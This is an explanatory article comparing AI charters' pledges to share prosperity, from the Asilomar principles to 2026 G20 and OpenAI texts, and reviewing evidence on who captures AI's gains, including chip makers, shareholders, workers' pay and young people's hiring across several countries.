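# Shared prosperity and inequality as goals of AI governance: turning pledges into policy

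## What have AI charters promised about sharing prosperity?

Shared prosperity, as a goal of AI governance, means that the wealth AI creates should reach the general public as well as the firms and investors that own the technology. Researchers, AI companies, campaign groups and governments have all publicly endorsed this goal since 2017. Most of these promises, or distributional pledges, take up a sentence or two in a longer document on another subject, usually safety or innovation.

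These promises would matter most if AI became transformative, meaning that its economic effect was comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. One example would be machines that did most paid work for less than a human wage. With a more ordinary technology, wages, competition and existing taxes spread some of the gains without any charter. If wages stopped being people's main source of income, the meaning of the promises would matter much more.

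National income is divided into a labour share and a capital share. The labour share goes to people for their work, as wages, benefits and the labour income of the self-employed. The capital share goes to owners of assets, as profit, interest and rent. In a country with an income of $100 billion whose workers receive $60 billion, the labour share is 60% and the capital share is 40%. If firms there replaced $10 billion of wages with software and kept the saving, the capital share would rise to 50%.

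Economic rent is income beyond what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. If a chipmaker would keep producing at $10,000 a chip but charges $30,000 because it has no competitor, it collects $20,000 of rent on each chip.

Governments can influence who shares in prosperity before or after markets distribute income. Redistribution uses taxes and transfers to change who has income afterwards, as when a state taxes an AI company's profit and sends every household a cheque. Predistribution changes who earns or owns things beforehand, as when every household receives shares in the company and collects the dividends. The word "shared" can describe either approach, as well as a free chatbot or a training course, and its meaning differs considerably across the main pledges.

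### The early texts, 2017 to 2019

The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), an early and influential charter, came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, where the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered leaders from universities and industry. Three of the 23 principles concern distribution. Under principle 14, "Shared Benefit", AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Under principle 15, "Shared Prosperity", the economic prosperity that AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity", but the principle makes nobody in particular responsible for sharing it. Principle 23 reserves superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, for the benefit of humanity "rather than one state or organization". The principle on research funding includes the question of how to "grow our prosperity through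 automation while maintaining people's resources and purpose", which the charter evidently treats as unsolved.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, promised to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The Charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The promise would therefore apply when wages might be under the greatest pressure. The Charter also says that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put someone else's interests ahead of their own, and the beneficiary can ordinarily go to court to enforce that duty, but the Charter names nobody who could do so on humanity's behalf.

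Governments followed in May 2019, when the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It was revised in 2023 and 2024. Under its first principle, on inclusive growth, stakeholders "should proactively engage" in managing AI responsibly, in pursuit of good outcomes "such as" augmenting human abilities and "reducing economic, social, gender and other inequalities". Unlike the Asilomar principles, it mentions inequality explicitly. The OECD's commentary on the principle, *Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being*, warns that unequal access to the technology could deepen existing divides within countries and between richer and poorer ones.

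### The texts of 2026

Four more major texts appeared in the first half of 2026. The first, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), dates from a January meeting in New Orleans, where the institute returned to the subject with a coalition opposed to replacing people with machines. Its line that the "benefits and economic prosperity created by AI should be shared broadly" closely follows the Asilomar one but drops the closing phrase about all of humanity. The line appears under the heading "Avoiding Concentration of Power", between a principle against AI monopolies and one against government bailouts for AI companies. This placement suggests a concern with who owns AI as well as with who receives help afterwards. Signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles.

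Ninety countries, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February, as did the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. The preamble states that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". The body is about access: affordable connectivity, open-source applications, training, and a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which the participants "take note of" as a "voluntary and non-binding framework". The declaration is a few pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

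OpenAI published two statements that spring and summer. In April its chief executive set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). The third, "Universal prosperity", is worded as a wish: "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life." Altman expected most of the benefit to come from giving everyone easy-to-use AI with plenty of computing power behind it. He added that "governments may need to consider new economic models" and that the industry needs to build a great deal of infrastructure to bring costs down. He also presented OpenAI's heavy purchases of computing power as an expression of the principle. On that reading, the company is already keeping its promise by growing, and any duty to redistribute money belongs to the state.

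The June plan, *Built for broad benefit*, goes a little further. In it, Altman and Pachocki (2026) made speeding up the economy "while working to ensure the gains are widely shared" one of OpenAI's three main goals. They wrote that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates", which is less than promising everyone a share. But they also rejected a future in which a few institutions control "most of the capability and most of the upside", which is clearer because "most" means more than half. Five days earlier, OpenAI (2026) had published a policy agenda that "contemplates" changes to taxes and benefits, as well as public wealth funds, through which a state holds shares and other assets for its citizens.

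The G20, a forum of large economies, took a different approach when its ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) is a template pledge with a blank for the signatory's name. Each signatory "pledges to put workers at the heart of this AI-driven transformation" and will invest in training and education "on a voluntary basis". Under the nine objectives that the G20 (2026) ministers adopted alongside it, signatories are to be companies, universities and research institutions. All nine objectives concern skills, training or the exchange of information about them. The seventh comes closest to an economic result, by supporting training programmes that "may be tied to hiring commitments upon completion".

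The Compact's reasoning is that skills lead to jobs and jobs lead to wages, so prosperity spreads through the labour share. That may well work while AI raises the demand for trained people. But it does little about the $10 billion that moved from wages to profit in the example above, because training affects who earns wages and doesn't change ownership. The two G20 texts also differ by one word. In the objectives, the ministers "will ensure" that benefits are widely shared, while a company that signs the Compact "will help ensure" it.

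The most recent text from several governments is narrower still. In the November *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on Government.nl, the signatories speak of building AI that is "widely available to all". Wide availability would let people use AI, but would not by itself give them any of the income it earns.

### Gains for everyone, or gaps that stop growing

A promise that everyone will gain is easier to keep than a promise that inequality will not rise. Suppose AI raises one household's income by 10%, from $20,000 to $22,000, and doubles another's, from $200,000 to $400,000. Both households gain, which is consistent with prosperity that benefits "all of humanity". But the richer household's income has risen from 10 times the poorer's to about 18 times, and the gap between them has grown from $180,000 to $378,000.

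Now suppose both incomes grow by 50%, to $30,000 and $300,000. The ratio stays at 10, so relative inequality has not changed, but the difference in dollars has grown by half. A promise to stop gaps from widening would need to specify whether it covers the ratio or the dollar difference. When the economy grows, a promise to keep the ratio from rising is stronger than a promise that both households will gain. If total income rises and the ratio stays the same, both households must gain, whereas both can gain while the ratio nearly doubles.

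By this test, the OECD text has the most demanding goal among the official texts because it aims at *reducing* inequalities, though only as one example of a good outcome. The Asilomar principles, the OpenAI Charter, the New Delhi declaration and the Compact do not mention economic inequality. OpenAI's June plan and the Pro-Human declaration fall in between, because they object to concentration without committing anyone to reducing inequality.

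Inequality has also dropped out of the G20's language. In September 2024, at Maceió in Brazil, the digital economy ministers of the G20 (2024) devoted a section of their declaration to AI for "inequality reduction" and expressed concern that AI might widen digital divides "within and between countries". The 2026 ministerial statement, the objectives and the Compact do not use the word "inequality". The comparison is imperfect, because the host had changed from Brazil to the United States and the later meeting was about innovation. The 2026 ministers did acknowledge the older G20 AI Principles, which derive from the OECD text, so the aim of reducing inequality survives by reference, although the Compact itself does not state it.

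Campaigners have been blunter. The AI Pledge for Humanity describes the world as already on a path of "ever more extreme inequality". More than 1,000 people have signed it, including the former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the economist Vernon Smith. Its signatories support a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, as a dividend on knowledge and creative work that everyone contributed to.

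### Six questions for every pledge

The table lists what each pledge specifies on the six points that any loan agreement settles: who owes, what they owe, to whom, how it is measured, when the obligation starts, and what happens after a breach. "Blank" means the text does not cover that point.

| Text | Who owes | What | To whom | By what measure | From when | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
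| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Blank | "Economic prosperity" | "All of humanity" | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | OpenAI | Use of its influence over AGI | Humanity | Blank | Once it has such influence | Blank |
| OECD Recommendation, 2019 | All "stakeholders" | Responsible stewardship, with lower inequality as one aim | "People and the planet" | Blank | Blank | Blank, though a committee reports on implementation |
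| Pro-Human declaration, January 2026 | Blank | "Benefits and economic prosperity" | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | Participants, voluntarily | Better access to AI resources | "Humanity" | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| OpenAI principles (Altman), April 2026 | OpenAI for access; governments, perhaps, for the rest | AI tools; "new economic models" | Everyone | Blank | Blank | Blank |
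| OpenAI plan (Altman and Pachocki), June 2026 | OpenAI | Work towards "an opportunity for a meaningful share" | Everyone | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| AI Prosperity Compact (U.S. Department of Commerce), September 2026 | Whoever signs | Investment in training | Workers | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| The AI Pledge for Humanity | Signatories with earnings from AI | Investment towards a basic income | Everyone | Blank ("meaningfully") | "Right now" | Blank |

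None of the texts in the table sets a measure, and none attaches a penalty to a breach. Some of the other entries are weaker than they look. The OECD makes stakeholders responsible for inclusive growth, but it defines them as all organisations and individuals "involved in, or affected by, AI systems", which includes a clerk who loses a job to software. The OECD does at least have a reporting procedure. A committee had to report to the organisation's Council after five years, and must continue to report regularly, on the Recommendation's implementation, dissemination and continued relevance, but it does not have to track any inequality figure.

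The campaign pledge is the only one that specifically calls for people who earn money from AI to contribute some of it, but it doesn't specify how much. A signatory with a fortune of $1 billion could give $100 and claim to have invested "meaningfully".

Some pledges include numbers, but most of these are outside the charters. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, as Fortune (2026) reported. In October the company said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, put the company's valuation earlier in the year at close to $1 trillion, which would make the stake worth roughly $50 billion. This answers two of the six questions, who gives and how much. The beneficiaries are still undecided, since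 the fund "might explore" larger gifts to non-profits or payments to "specific populations". On how the pledge can be checked, AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reported that the fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic. A non-profit foundation would have to give away at least a set fraction of its assets every year, and anyone could read its tax returns.

### Why the drafters left so much blank

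One reason these pledges lack detail is that broad wording attracts more signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers compiled a long list of views from existing reports, looked for overlap, and surveyed participants before the meeting. Small groups then rewrote the principles, sometimes producing several rival versions of one, and a final survey tested every version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants. Such a high threshold removes detail, because someone who wants a wealth tax and someone who wants cheap software can both vote for "shared broadly", but one of them will withdraw support if the principle specifies a tax rate.

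Individual signatories held more specific views that principle 15 does not include. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued that people are more likely to misuse AI in a society with "a lot of inequality", so sharing its benefits was "very central to the safety question". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, worried about job loss and the need for "guaranteed health-care, education and basic income".

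Among states, the same pressure takes the form of concern for sovereignty. The consensus statement from the G20 ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill called on members to write their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", with allowance for "different levels of development" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026). A single target for labour's share of income would be a poor fit for countries as different as India and Germany.

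Drafters also cite uncertainty about the technology. The OECD wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time" and noted that future uses of AI "may be hard to foresee". This concern is reasonable, since the OECD had to rewrite its definition of an AI system within five years. Altman made adaptability one of OpenAI's five principles because, he argued, an unpredictable future requires the company to "update our positions as we learn more". But he promised to be open about when and why the principles change, and said he was "quite confident" that universal prosperity would stay important.

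Uncertainty only partly explains why these documents are vague about sharing prosperity, because several are precise about other things that are just as hard to foresee. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to AGI, and gives as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the June plan, Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. The Pro-Human declaration includes criminal penalties for executives responsible for certain products aimed at children. And although the G20 works by consensus, its ministers reaffirmed a commitment in 2024 to halve the digital divide between men and women by 2030.

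A pledge can include a number without a forecast. A percentage of profit or shares scales with the gains, however large they turn out to be, and a commitment can be set to take effect only after a specified event, as with the tiers of unemployment in Anthropic's policy framework. Pledges probably leave out numbers more because people disagree over who should pay than because they don't know what AI will do.

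Broad wording has made these promises easier to agree on. The OECD's wording passed into the G20 AI Principles within weeks, and governments that agree on very little else have endorsed the New Delhi text. But it also makes the promises almost impossible to break. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 40% over the next decade, OpenAI could still truthfully point to its free products, the Compact's signatories to their training courses, and the states that met in New Delhi to wider access.

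Vague pledges are also easy to drop. When the term "inequality" disappeared from the G20's language, no government had to explain why, because none had promised a result. A standing institution could at least ask for an explanation. But the day before the Compact appeared, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that, ahead of the leaders' summit in Miami in December, Washington would press the other members not to establish new AI oversight bodies.

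## Who is capturing the gains from AI so far?

The charters promise to share the gains from AI at some point, but markets have been dividing those gains since companies began selling chatbots. Users, workers, firms that adopt AI, AI developers, suppliers of chips and energy, and governments can each get a share, and the size of each share depends largely on who faces competition.

### How a $90 saving divides

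Suppose a law firm pays a translator $100 to translate each contract, and an AI system can do the job equally well with $10 of computing power and electricity. The price of the AI service determines who keeps the $90 saving.

If many developers offer systems of the same quality, they undercut one another until the price is close to $10, and the law firm keeps the $90. If only one developer has such a system, it can charge $99, which is still less than the translator charges. The law firm then keeps $1 and the developer keeps $89.

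Competition among developers does little for the law firm if the developers all need something scarce. Suppose every system runs on a chip that only one company makes, and that company can't meet demand. The developers bid against each other for chips until chips and running costs together come to $99 a contract. They make no profit, and the chip maker gets the $89. An electricity shortage would send money to power companies in the same way. The table also includes a mixed case, with some competition at every stage.

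| Market | Price per contract | Law firm gains | Developer gains | Chip maker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many developers, plentiful chips | $10 | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| One developer, plentiful chips | $99 | $1 | $89 | $0 |
| Many developers, one scarce chip | $99 | $1 | $0 | $89 |
| Some competition throughout | $40 | $60 | $10 | $20 |

The law firm may not keep its share. Rivals could force it to cut its fees, passing the saving on to clients, or its staff could bargain for higher pay. Governments then tax whatever ends up as profit or wages. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, a developer without competitors would owe about $19 in tax on its $89.

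The table leaves out the translator, who used to earn the $100. A translator who moves to other work worth $60 loses $40, so the overall gain is $50 rather than $90. One who finds no other work loses the full $100, more than everyone else's combined gain of $90.

A low price also helps people who never hired a translator. Someone willing to pay up to $40 to have a family letter translated would not pay $100, but at $10 that person buys the translation and gains $30. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and the price, and GDP doesn't include this benefit.

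### Users: falling prices and free tools

The price of AI of a given quality has fallen extremely fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. The price fell by more than 99% in two years, from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in November 2022 to 7 cents for a Google model in October 2024. Customers who always want the newest model have not seen a similar drop, because developers charge more for their best systems.

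Many people pay nothing for AI, so spending is a poor measure of what they gain from it. *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Collis and Brynjolfsson, 2025) instead uses how much Americans would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024 across about 82 million adult users. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together took in only about $7 billion from generative AI that year.

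The $97 billion is a rough figure. People usually ask for more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. The estimate also leaves out any gains to businesses. Richer people can afford to hold out for a higher sum, so a dollar total is a poor measure of how evenly the benefit is spread. Consumer surplus also isn't income, so it doesn't help people pay rent if the same technology reduces their wages.

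The gap between what users gained and what sellers earned fits an older finding. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. For generative AI in 2024, even if all $7 billion of revenue had been profit, developers would have kept about 7% of the combined $104 billion. The later evidence is therefore consistent with Nordhaus's finding for developers, at least in those early years, but much less so when chip makers are included.

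### Developers, chips and electricity

Developers were losing money while their revenue grew. OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent $6.7 billion on research and development alone, according to figures from The Information reported by Reuters. Those figures are more than a year old, and revenue in this industry can multiply within a year, but at the time investors were paying for much of the research behind the product. In the translation example, it is as if the developer charged $8 for a contract that cost $10 to process, so that the law firm gained $92 and the developer's investors lost $2. Investors accept such losses because they expect profits later, so users may now be getting a better deal than they will once developers have to cover all their costs.

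Much of the money that investors and large technology companies put into AI goes straight to suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other large US companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Projections for 2026 are close to $600 billion in the United States and more than $1 trillion worldwide.

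Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run advanced AI, has gained the most from this spending. In its financial year to January 2025, it reported revenue of $130.5 billion. Its gross margin was 75%, meaning the products cost about a quarter of what they sold for, and its net income after all expenses and taxes was $72.9 billion, or 56% of revenue. In the quarter to October 2025, it sold $57 billion of products and again kept 56% as net income. These results are close to the scarce-chip row of the table. Some of the profit pays for years of design work and some is economic rent, but company accounts do not separate the two.

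Nvidia's profit that year equaled about three-quarters of the $97 billion in consumer surplus. The comparison is loose, because Nvidia sells worldwide and the surplus covers only American consumers. Still, it suggests that the companies behind AI together keep more than 2% of the value. Nordhaus's 2% is also an average over half a century, during which competitors had time to copy most inventions. Nvidia's margins may shrink too if rival chips catch up.

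Electricity suppliers have gained customers, while some other users of the grid may face higher bills or delays, even if they never buy or sell AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. AI accounts for only part of that. In Virginia, a study for the state legislature found that data centres were paying the full cost of their service. But it estimated that the power plants and lines needed for future demand, together with higher energy prices, could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs. In West London, where a cluster of data centres contributed to a shortage of grid capacity, some housing developers heard from 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for a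 connection.

### Who owns the companies that gain

Shareholders have gained before most of the expected profits have arrived, because share prices reflect what investors think companies will earn. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight companies with large AI businesses, including Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft, make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. That figure measures concentration, and not all of it is due to AI, since it includes the value of Apple's phones and Amazon's shops. Share prices were historically high in August 2026, so part of this wealth could disappear if AI earns less than investors expect.

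Share ownership is far more unequal than income. In the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts for 2025, the richest tenth of US households held nearly 90% of household-owned shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half held about 1%. If AI raised the value of those holdings by $1 trillion, and everyone's holdings rose in proportion, households in the top tenth would gain about $65,000 each on average, and those in the bottom half about $150. The real gap is somewhat smaller because these figures leave out shares in workplace pension plans, which more people have.

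The public has even less access to companies that don't trade on a stock exchange. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of it and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, held about 26%. Employees and other investors held the rest. Unusually, the foundation's gains are meant for charitable purposes, but private owners still held most of the company's value.

### Firms that use AI, and governments

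Firms that adopt AI have seen smaller gains so far than firms that supply it. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, mainly in support functions. They expected larger productivity gains over the next three years than they had seen so far, a moderately negative effect on employment, and no significant fall in their selling prices.

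If the firms are right about their prices, owners or employees will keep most of the saving. But firms are not very good at predicting what their competitors will force them to do. For example, the developers selling GPT-3.5-level models in 2022 might not have planned on the 99% price cut that followed.

Some evidence suggests that the gains go to larger firms. Babina and colleagues (2024), whose work Marciniak summarises, found that US companies that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value. These gains went mostly to larger firms and coincided with greater industry concentration. But the investments were mostly in AI that predated chatbots, and successful firms may simply have had more money to invest, so the finding is only weak evidence of generative AI's effects.

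Governments take part of the gain through existing taxes. Nvidia recorded $84 billion of profit before tax in the year to January 2025 and $11.1 billion of income tax worldwide, or about 13%. Loss-making developers owe little or no profit tax. Governments also lose revenue when a firm replaces a taxed wage with software, unless the worker finds another job or the saving becomes profit elsewhere. A few governments also own stakes in AI firms. China has invested through state-backed funds for more than a decade, and Britain started a £500 million AI venture fund in 2026, far less than private companies are spending.

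### Workers: from the early experiments to the payroll data

The first experiments were encouraging for workers, particularly inexperienced ones. In 2023 Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals a set of writing tasks. Those who could use ChatGPT finished 40% faster and produced work that graders rated 18% better, and the weaker writers improved most. In a study first circulated that year, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents and found that they resolved 15% more problems an hour with an AI assistant. New and less skilled agents gained most, while the best ones became slightly faster but sometimes gave slightly worse answers.

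Later studies support the claim that AI can help beginners with particular tasks, but they have not shown that beginners as a group earn more or find work more easily. A beginner may do better work with AI and still find fewer employers who want to hire beginners. The common conclusion that AI would narrow the gaps between workers is therefore still unproven. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in occupations highly exposed to text and image generators lost both work and earnings, and those with strong records fared no better.

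#### How much of the saved time reached pay

Denmark has the best data on whether workers get paid for being more productive, because researchers can link survey answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and received about 25,000 responses in late 2024. It compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT came out.

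Users said they saved 2.8% of their working time on average, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Many experiments found gains of 15% or more, partly because they focused on jobs where AI helps most. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers as higher earnings. For someone on $60,000 a year, 2.8% of working time is worth $1,680, of which they would receive $50 to $118 in higher pay.

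*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses data through December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch. The average effects on earnings and hours were still about zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out changes larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large benefits.

The 3% to 7% figure is less certain than it looks. The newer estimates do not quite rule out a pay rise of just under 2%, which would mean that workers kept about 70% of the benefit if they still saved 2.8% of their time. But the central estimate is zero, so most likely very little of the benefit reached pay.

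It is hard to tell who got the rest. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. That suggests employers received extra work for the same wages. But the researchers had company financial data only up to 2022, so they could not check whether profits rose. AI also created some of the extra work, such as checking its output or, for teachers, spotting homework that a chatbot wrote.

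Chatbot users were more likely to move to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Too few people moved to change the average. AI may also explain only part of the difference, because ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

#### Fewer openings for the young in the United States

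The most worrying evidence for workers is about people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then tracked employment in each group by age.

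Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe young people's employment in the exposed jobs as 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). The shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

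Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, and departures from these jobs did not rise. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist their own work. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which are often large in exposed occupations. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%, so there was no sign of general job losses.

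The measured gap is large, but it is much less clear how much of it AI caused. Higher interest rates and remote work explain little of it, but education explains more. The most exposed occupations employ many graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations halved, from 18% to 9%. With controls for all three, it was 8%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The data can't distinguish between two explanations for this. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates' job prospects, such as the pandemic's effect on their schooling. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect.

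The timing is also hard to interpret. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic but had been losing ground since mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. By November 2022 they had returned to roughly their 2018–2019 relative position. A simple post-boom correction should have ended about there, but the decline continued for more than three years. That continued decline makes AI a more plausible cause but doesn't rule out others.

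The 19% figure also may not apply to the whole country. ADP's customers are larger than the typical US employer, and exposed occupations are over-represented among their staff. In a national census survey, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers was only about 2% from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13% in the ADP data for a similar period. The survey's margin of error included zero.

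#### Evidence from other countries

France has a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compared more than 1,500 occupations using administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs. Between November 2022 and March 2026, hiring of 21- to 29-year-olds on permanent contracts fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap was 20.8 percentage points for this age group and narrower for older workers.

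Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the decline in exposed occupations at about 75,000 permanent hires a year. This figure measures a drop in hiring rather than jobs lost to AI. If it corresponds to the whole 28.3% fall, a 7.5% fall like the one in the least exposed jobs would account for about 20,000 of those hires. Only the other 55,000 or so would be specific to exposed occupations, and AI may not be responsible for all of them. Young people were also leaving permanent jobs less often, which reduces the need for replacements. Departures fell 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

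So in France, as in the American payroll data, the harm seems to fall on people trying to get hired, while those who already have jobs keep them. A young person who can't find a first job may lose years of experience and pay, and these losses don't show up in the wages of current staff.

Statistics Canada is more sceptical. It found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Another Statistics Canada paper, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI.

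The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, while workers left or lost jobs at similar rates in both. This looks like the French and American pattern. But the bank was explaining a rise in unemployment risk since 2019, and that rise also began before chatbots could have caused it.

In Norway, 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average. Effects on jobs should therefore appear there early. Researchers using three methods found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026).

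#### Do the firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

Most of these studies compare occupations, and exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. A more direct test is to compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't. If AI is the cause, junior jobs should disappear mainly at the firms that adopted it.

Two studies tested whether early-career employment fell more at workplaces that took up generative AI, and they reached opposite answers. In the United States, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used résumé data on 62 million workers at 285,000 firms and found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that the number of young people in exposed occupations also fell, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

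The two teams measured adoption differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Hosseini and Lichtinger counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. Such firms are probably making deeper changes than a workplace that encourages staff to use a chatbot. They may also differ in other ways, for example by reorganising their whole workforce at the same time. The Danish survey comes closer to measuring actual use, but its pay and employment data stop in December 2024, before many of the current AI agents existed. Together, the studies suggest that encouraging chatbot use had little effect on junior jobs in the first two years, and that deeper adoption may have a larger one.

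Findings on pay are also conflicting. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane et al., 2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared, while unemployment did not change. That may be good news for workers, but average earnings can also rise without anyone getting a raise if employers hire fewer low-paid beginners.

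### Labour's share of income

The labour share combines all these effects into one number. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. For most of the second half of the twentieth century it was above 60%. The figure covers businesses outside farming, so it is not exactly labour's share of national income.

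AI can't explain most of that fall, because it began around 2000. Economists have blamed older kinds of automation, import competition and the growing power of large firms, among other things. The studies of workers also give little reason to think AI has reduced total wages much so far. The Congressional Research Service reported no evidence that AI had caused widespread disruption to the labour market as of July 2026.

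AI profits are still small compared with the whole economy. Nvidia's $72.9 billion profit was about a quarter of 1% of US GDP, and its profit in the quarter to October 2025 would come to around 0.4% if sustained for a year. Even if all of that had come out of American wages, which it did not, the labour share would have fallen by less than one percentage point. A much larger shift would require AI to replace far more labour than it has so far. The size of that shift would depend partly on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily capital can replace labour.

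## What would happen to wages and inequality if AI could do nearly all work?

Most economists who have modelled an economy in which AI can do nearly all work expect labour's share of income to fall, in many models to almost nothing. They disagree much more about wages, which can rise while labour's share falls if total income grows fast enough. For example, if total income grew from $100 billion to $1 trillion while workers' share fell from 60% to 10%, their total pay would rise from $60 billion to $100 billion.

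### Tasks that machines take over, and new ones for people

Much of this work builds on a model in which production consists of tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the example of a shirt, which requires design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, marketing and sales. Either people or capital (machines and software) can do each task. Automation lets capital do a task that previously required a person, and this affects workers in two opposing ways. The displacement effect is the loss of the task, which always lowers labour's share of the income from production. The productivity effect is the increase in demand for workers in the remaining tasks, which occurs because lower costs raise output.

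Total wages equal the value employers produce times labour's share of it. If an industry produces $100 million of value and pays $60 million in wages, labour's share is 60%. If software reduces that share to 50%, wages fall to $55 million when output grows by 10%, but rise to $65 million when it grows by 30%. Workers may therefore fare worst with a mediocre technology that is just good enough to replace them but adds little output.

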